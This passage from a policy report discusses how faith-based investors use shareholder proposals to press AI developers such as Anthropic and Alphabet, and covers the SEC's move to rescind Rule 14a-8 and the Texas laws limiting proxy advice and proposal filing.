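Members could instead press listed companies that own part of an AI developer. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* by Nicholas Zinner (2026; not ICCR's Josh Zinner), Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%. Microsoft also bought shares, but all three companies hold Class N stock, which normally has no vote. A filer who wanted Alphabet to back a proposal at Anthropic would first have to persuade Page and Brin, and even then Alphabet normally could not vote for it.

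The backers' contracts may give them more influence than their shares do. Google still has up to $10 billion in conditional financing to provide, and several chip companies supply Anthropic with the computing power it needs. Nicholas Zinner points out that these contracts give suppliers rights their shares do not, but that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company. An ICCR member could ask Amazon or Microsoft to make human rights due diligence a condition of future deals. This request is more promising than asking them to vote, though they have commercial reasons to refuse. Google also competes with Anthropic, so any demand it made for more caution would look self-interested.

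### The case for investor influence, and the case against

Those who think investors can influence AI developers mostly argue that oversight protects the business. Juana Lee of SHARE says that giving a board committee a clear mandate would allow "timely escalation when risks arise." Marian Macindoe of Parnassus expects such a mandate to help avoid unintended consequences and strengthen trust and long-term value. Rasmus Bessing of PFA Pension points to other companies that have formalized board oversight of AI. On this view, a proposal can be useful even if it loses, because it draws managers' attention to a problem before it leads to a lawsuit.

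Alphabet's reply partly supports this. SHARE got the board to state which committees handle which AI risks, which is a real gain in disclosure, though a small one for a year's work. There is much less evidence that AI proposals work as an early warning. The examples SHARE gave, such as the $68 million settlement over recordings by Google Assistant, were already public when shareholders voted.

Investors bought shares in Anthropic's offering with the founders' control intact, even though AI developers' need for money ought to give investors more power. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in commitments, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of September 30, 2026. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, so it may well have to raise more, but the offering was investors' best chance to bargain. Investors who refuse dual-class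 shares on principle have usually given up money, which helps explain why they bought. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that listed with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4.

The sceptics' simplest point is that the votes are non-binding and insiders control the outcome. At Alphabet, insider control doesn't fully explain the defeat of SHARE's proposal, since most outside investors rejected it too. Low votes also weaken private dialogue. Mishra suggests that companies have become less willing to negotiate over environmental and social proposals because they expect such proposals to do badly.

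Competition is the harder obstacle. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as a statement that the company will not slow down unilaterally and expects to lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its research. If that is right, even a sympathetic board would resist a request that put the company behind. Investors who own shares in several competitors could ask them all for the same restraint, which is roughly what ICCR tries to do when it approaches a whole sector. But they would also need influence at OpenAI and xAI, where they have almost none so far.

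The sceptics have the stronger case where a request would slow a developer down or reduce its revenue. But investors have a reasonable chance of getting information, particularly when they ask for it the way SHARE did in 2025. Anthropic's listing also helps, since a public company has to keep describing its risks to shareholders whether or not anyone files a proposal.

### No proposal on loss of control

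ICCR's members do not appear to have filed a proposal about people losing control of very capable AI systems, which is the gravest worry of some AI researchers. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* lists privacy, bias, misinformation, surveillance, child safety and weapons among the subjects of AI proposals in those years, but not loss of control. The AI proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot don't address it either. The closest proposal is probably the Nathan Cummings Foundation's request to Equifax about AI agents.

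This is understandable, because ICCR's members usually start from people who have already been harmed, and a possible future catastrophe hasn't harmed anyone yet. It is also hard to say what a company should disclose about such a risk. But a permanent loss of control would surely count among the severe harms that the UN Guiding Principles put first.

A filer wouldn't need to prove that the danger is real, because Anthropic's S-1 warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Lichtenberg notes. Shareholders could ask which directors are responsible for that risk, what evidence would lead them to halt the training or release of a model, and whether they have ever done so. The founders could vote the proposal down, but the board would normally have to publish a reply.

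## The conservative case against ICCR's method: Texas and the SEC

SHARE lost both its votes at Alphabet, but the company had to print SHARE's proposals and send them to every shareholder. Many conservatives and business groups object to that obligation. Since 2025, Texas has restricted advice on shareholder votes, and the SEC has stopped reviewing disputes over proposals and moved to rescind Rule 14a-8. Some on the right disapprove of these changes because conservative activists also file proposals, including some on AI.

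### Other people's money

Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, makes a persuasive version of the argument in Bloomberg Government's *Restore Corporate Discipline by Reining in Shareholder Proposals* (2025). He argues that shareholders with very small stakes take up the time of directors, managers and lawyers, and that the other owners pay for it. In his view, proposals began as a tool of good governance, but activists now use them for and against almost any cause. Cunningham understands why people want companies to respond to society's concerns, but he doesn't think the corporate ballot should be a public referendum. He points out that shareholders who dislike how a company is run can replace its directors.

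SEC chairman Paul Atkins lists politicized shareholder meetings among the reasons fewer companies are publicly traded (*Keynote Address by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Company Appeal*, 2025). Kristen Malinconico of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, borrows SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda's phrase "tyranny of the minority" and says that people saving for retirement bear the cost. The critics also say fiduciary duty means that those who look after other people's savings should seek returns. Another commissioner, Hester Peirce, wants to protect investors from proposals "not aimed at maximizing corporate value" (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, *The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026).

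ICCR doesn't accept that its members must choose between values and returns. In its voting guide, ICCR presents proposals as a way to alert boards to risks they may have missed. Josh Zinner calls the SEC's complaints about activists "tired attacks, consistently disproven" in Wokaty's *ICCR Responds to the SEC's Proposal to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026).

ICCR has the stronger argument on cost. Atkins cited a 2020 SEC estimate that a company can spend up to $150,000 on a proposal, not counting managers' time. The SEC now expects rescission to save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, according to McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026), a set of talking points against rescission. At Alphabet, $49,000 is less than a thousandth of a cent per voting share. The distraction Cunningham complains of is harder to measure in dollars.

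Proposals are also unlikely to deter many companies from going public. Fewer than 6% of the proposals Cooley tracked in 2026 went to companies that listed since 2016, and none went to a company that listed after 2021.

The voting results support the critics. Shareholders voted on 334 proposals in the year to June 2026 and passed 13, all on governance, according to *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* (McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, 2026). None of the 110 social proposals passed. By Atkins's figures, average support for environmental and social proposals fell from 28.5% in 2022 to 12.9% in 2025. ICCR doesn't aim for majority support, but without it, most shareholders are paying, however little, for questions they don't want to ask.

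Neither side has much evidence about how social proposals affect company value. McRitchie cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that a company's shares rose about 1.3% more than expected when a governance proposal passed. This is a good argument against rescinding the whole rule, which would end governance proposals too. But the finding is little evidence about AI proposals, which never pass and mostly concern social questions. The SEC put no dollar value on any benefit of the rule, so its estimate can't show that rescission would leave shareholders better off.

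In a House Judiciary Committee inquiry, congressional critics made the more serious accusation that investors, including several of ICCR's religious members, had violated antitrust law through their strategies on environmental and social harms. ICCR replied in August 2025 that the Constitution protects religious investors' right to invest according to their beliefs. That is a good defense of how a church invests its own money, but antitrust law concerns its agreements with others. This could matter for AI if members ever asked several developers to slow down together, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products is a classic antitrust concern.

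### Is there a right to a non-binding vote?

Atkins also questioned whether ICCR's method has any basis in state law. Rule 14a-8 lets a company leave out a proposal that is not a proper subject for shareholder action under the law of the state where the company is incorporated. For more than two-thirds of S&P 500 companies that state is Delaware, and Atkins suggested that Delaware law gives shareholders no right to vote on non-binding requests. Leo Strine, then a Delaware judge, ridiculed such votes as "imaginary voting" in 2007. If Atkins is right, a Delaware company with a supporting legal opinion could exclude almost any proposal ICCR's members file.

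ICCR's reply was weaker than the argument. It called the idea a radical departure from more than 80 years of precedent, but practice under a federal rule can't settle what Delaware law allows. ICCR's voting guide also describes non-binding proposals as a right mandated by Congress. The Securities Exchange Act gives the SEC broad power to regulate how companies solicit votes, but it doesn't mention shareholder proposals.

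Still, the lack of a right to make non-binding requests doesn't mean they are prohibited. Ising, Kim and colleagues point out in *Atkins on Challenges to Non-Binding Shareholder Proposals & DE/TX Law* (2025) that Delaware's courts had never directly addressed the question. The SEC's own rule presumes that such requests are proper unless a company shows otherwise, and even Strine said that the SEC had made them up and that Delaware was "fine with it."

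The SEC could have put the question to the Delaware Supreme Court, which in 2008 answered a similar one within 20 days. No company had yet accepted Atkins's invitation to test the argument when Zepralka and colleagues reviewed the 2026 season.

### Texas and the advice shareholders get

Texas Senate Bill 2337, which the governor signed on June 20, 2025, regulates paid advice on shareholder votes at public companies that are based or incorporated in Texas, or that propose to reincorporate there. Advisers who consider "nonfinancial" factors, such as ESG or diversity, must tell clients that the advice is not solely in shareholders' financial interest and explain why. They must also notify the company and post a disclosure on their own website.

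The law affects the two dominant proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, whose recommendations matter to ICCR's members. Cooley found that social proposals averaged 34% support in 2026 when ISS backed them and 10% when it didn't. Some of that gap probably exists because ISS backs proposals that investors would have supported anyway.

In late August 2025 a federal judge stopped Texas from enforcing the law against ISS and Glass Lewis, but left it in effect for everyone else. ICCR publishes a voting guide and collects dues from members, so it had some reason to worry that Texas would treat it as a paid adviser. In November, ICCR sued the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton. Its co-plaintiffs were United Church Funds, a church investment manager, and Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on sustainability. They argue that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech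 and is unconstitutionally vague, according to ICCR's *Advocates Sue Attorney General Ken Paxton to Stop Legislation*. Charles Buck, who leads United Church Funds, says Texas could mistake even ordinary good-faith stewardship for something unlawful.

The free speech claim looks strong because Texas burdens advice based on the reasons behind it and makes advisers describe their own views in the state's terms. ICCR also says in its voting guide that the law discourages speech about investing based on religious belief. This point is a little awkward for the plaintiffs, who also object to the label "nonfinancial," arguing that social and environmental factors can be central to long-term returns. A church that opposes autonomous weapons because of its faith is not acting solely for financial reasons. It would presumably be willing to say so, but it can still object to the state dictating the disclaimer.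 ICCR's own case appears to have no ruling yet.

A separate Texas law, in force since September 2025, lets companies that opt in restrict who can file shareholder proposals. They can require a filer to own $1 million of their shares, which is 500 times the SEC's lowest threshold of $2,000, or 3% of the voting stock. The filer must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, is incorporated in Texas, so ICCR's members could face these conditions at a frontier AI developer. Atkins said in his speech that the SEC should let companies exclude proposals that don't meet these conditions.

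### From suspended reviews to a plan for repeal

On November 17, 2025, the SEC's staff announced it would stop giving views on most requests to exclude proposals. It cited the large amount of guidance already available and a shortage of resources after that fall's government shutdown. Companies still had to give notice of an exclusion. If a company stated that it had a reasonable basis, the staff sent a letter of no objection without judging whether it did. Zepralka and colleagues counted about 158 such responses to 191 notices.

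In January 2026 the SEC's staff began objecting when anyone with less than $5 million of a company's shares posted a notice of exempt solicitation on EDGAR, the SEC's database. SHARE's memos to Alphabet's shareholders are notices of this kind. The staff said these voluntary filings were being abused, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). Small filers can still publish their memos elsewhere, but investors are less likely to find them.

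Without a referee, some filers went to court. In February the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which had negotiated the Equifax agreement, sued Axon, a maker of Tasers and police body cameras, for seeking to exclude the foundation's proposal on disclosing political spending. They later settled. Four New York City pension funds sued AT&T for excluding a proposal on workforce diversity, and AT&T quickly agreed to put it to a vote.

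AT&T's reversal suggests that a lawsuit can work as a bargaining tool, but few small filers can afford one. In July Atkins said that the staff's withdrawal "did not create the chaos that many feared," and noted that filers had brought only six lawsuits over exclusions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. Zepralka and colleagues found no material rise in the rate of exclusion, which partly supports his view. The small number of lawsuits is weaker evidence, because companies excluded 97 proposals from ICCR's members alone, and many of the filers may have thought the exclusion was wrong but not worth the legal fees.

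Investors spent much of the season defending the staff's reviews. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Advocates Are Fighting the Wrong Battle on Rule 14a-8* (2026) warned in February that this was a mistake, because the SEC might well repeal the whole rule. On August 14 the staff ended the no-action process completely, and on September 16 the SEC proposed rescinding the rule.

### What filers could do without Rule 14a-8

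Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, denies that the SEC wants to silence shareholders. He argues that Congress never authorized the SEC to decide what shareholders may vote on, and that states competing to attract companies will write sensible rules of their own. No state currently requires companies to publish shareholder proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. The SEC says in its fact sheet *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that this is because the federal rule has held back state law.

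That is plausible, but states compete to attract companies, and insiders often decide where a company incorporates. Since 2024, 26 companies have asked shareholders to approve a move from Delaware to Nevada or Texas. Shareholders approved 88% of these proposals, but Cooley estimates that average support among non-insiders was only 43%. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports warnings of a "race to bottom" between states, and these figures give some reason to expect one.

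If the SEC rescinds the rule, filers could ask companies to print their proposals voluntarily. They could also rely on a company's bylaws, though boards can often change those without a shareholder vote. Otherwise they would have to send out proxy materials at their own expense.

The SEC also wants to amend Rule 14a-4(c), which would make it harder to win votes this way. Shareholders who return a company's proxy card authorize managers to vote on their behalf. Under the current rule, if a filer gives timely notice and solicits enough shareholders, managers can't use that authority on a proposal they left off the card. The amendment would let them use it if they briefly described the proposal, said how they intended to vote, and gave shareholders a box to tick if they objected. A single box could cover every omitted proposal.

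A shareholder who overlooked the box would in effect vote with management, so a filer could pay to contact thousands of investors and still lose the votes of those who missed it. The SEC's proposing release, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), discusses the alternatives of reversing the default and requiring a separate box for each proposal. Either would be fairer to filers. The SEC also proposes to abolish notices of exempt solicitation for everyone, including the largest holders.

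Filers could still write to managers, ask for meetings and vote against directors. But they couldn't bring more lawsuits like the ones against Axon and AT&T, which depended on Rule 14a-8.

The comment period closed on November 20, 2026. The day before, Jihyun Oh, stated clerk of the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.), wrote to oppose the proposal, as PC(USA) (2026) reported. ICCR had sent its own letter in September. McRitchie thinks the SEC could hold a final vote before the 2027 season. Webb and Gambetta's experts say that opponents could sue and that a court might pause the change. For now the rule remains in force, but SEC staff no longer help settle disputes about it.

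### Conservatives file AI proposals too

The conservative National Legal and Policy Center also filed a proposal at Alphabet's 2025 meeting, on the company's use of data for AI. It won about 12% of the vote, not far behind SHARE's AI proposal. Inspire Investing, a Christian asset manager, filed another on AI bias against religious and political views, which got less than 1%. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reported that all three were defeated.

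In 2026 a conservative group's proposal on training data at Alphabet won more than three times as much support as SHARE's charter amendment. Investors seem to have cared more about what a proposal asked for than about the politics of the group that filed it. Companies can face lawsuits over the data they use to train AI, so shareholders may want to know about that data whatever their politics.

Most conservative proposals do much worse. Anti-ESG proposals averaged 5% support in 2026, according to Cooley, and those on social topics at technology companies averaged 2%. Technology companies received 28% of all anti-ESG submissions, and AI was among the common subjects. Zepralka and colleagues calculate that anti-ESG proposals made up about a fifth of all proposals that went to a vote, and none passed.

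These proposals help explain why published averages differ. Cooley counts them separately and gets an average of 15% for other social proposals, whereas McCarthy and colleagues include them and get 9.6%. McCarthy and colleagues say that including them makes no material difference, but it probably does if Cooley's figures are right. The periods also differ, since Cooley starts in January and McCarthy and colleagues start the previous July. The lower figure is weak evidence that investors have lost interest in ICCR's causes, because it partly reflects votes against proposals from ICCR's opponents.

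Stefan Padfield works for the National Center for Public Policy Research, perhaps the most prominent filer of anti-ESG shareholder proposals. Soon after Atkins's speech, Padfield (2025) argued against ending shareholder proposals, in *SEC aim to end shareholder proposals won't depoliticize corporations*. He argues that executives and employees bring politics into companies themselves, and that progressive filers have already achieved much of what they wanted. He concludes that conservatives need proposals more than progressives do, and that without them companies would face a "one-way ratchet toward ideological capture."

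Padfield would instead let companies exclude certain proposals if they could demonstrate political neutrality. Someone would have to decide which companies were neutral, and Atkins is trying to stop the SEC from making such judgments. But ICCR could make many of the same arguments as Padfield. He believes that even a losing proposal can produce disclosure and pressure, and that abolishing non-binding proposals would leave ordinary investors without a voice.
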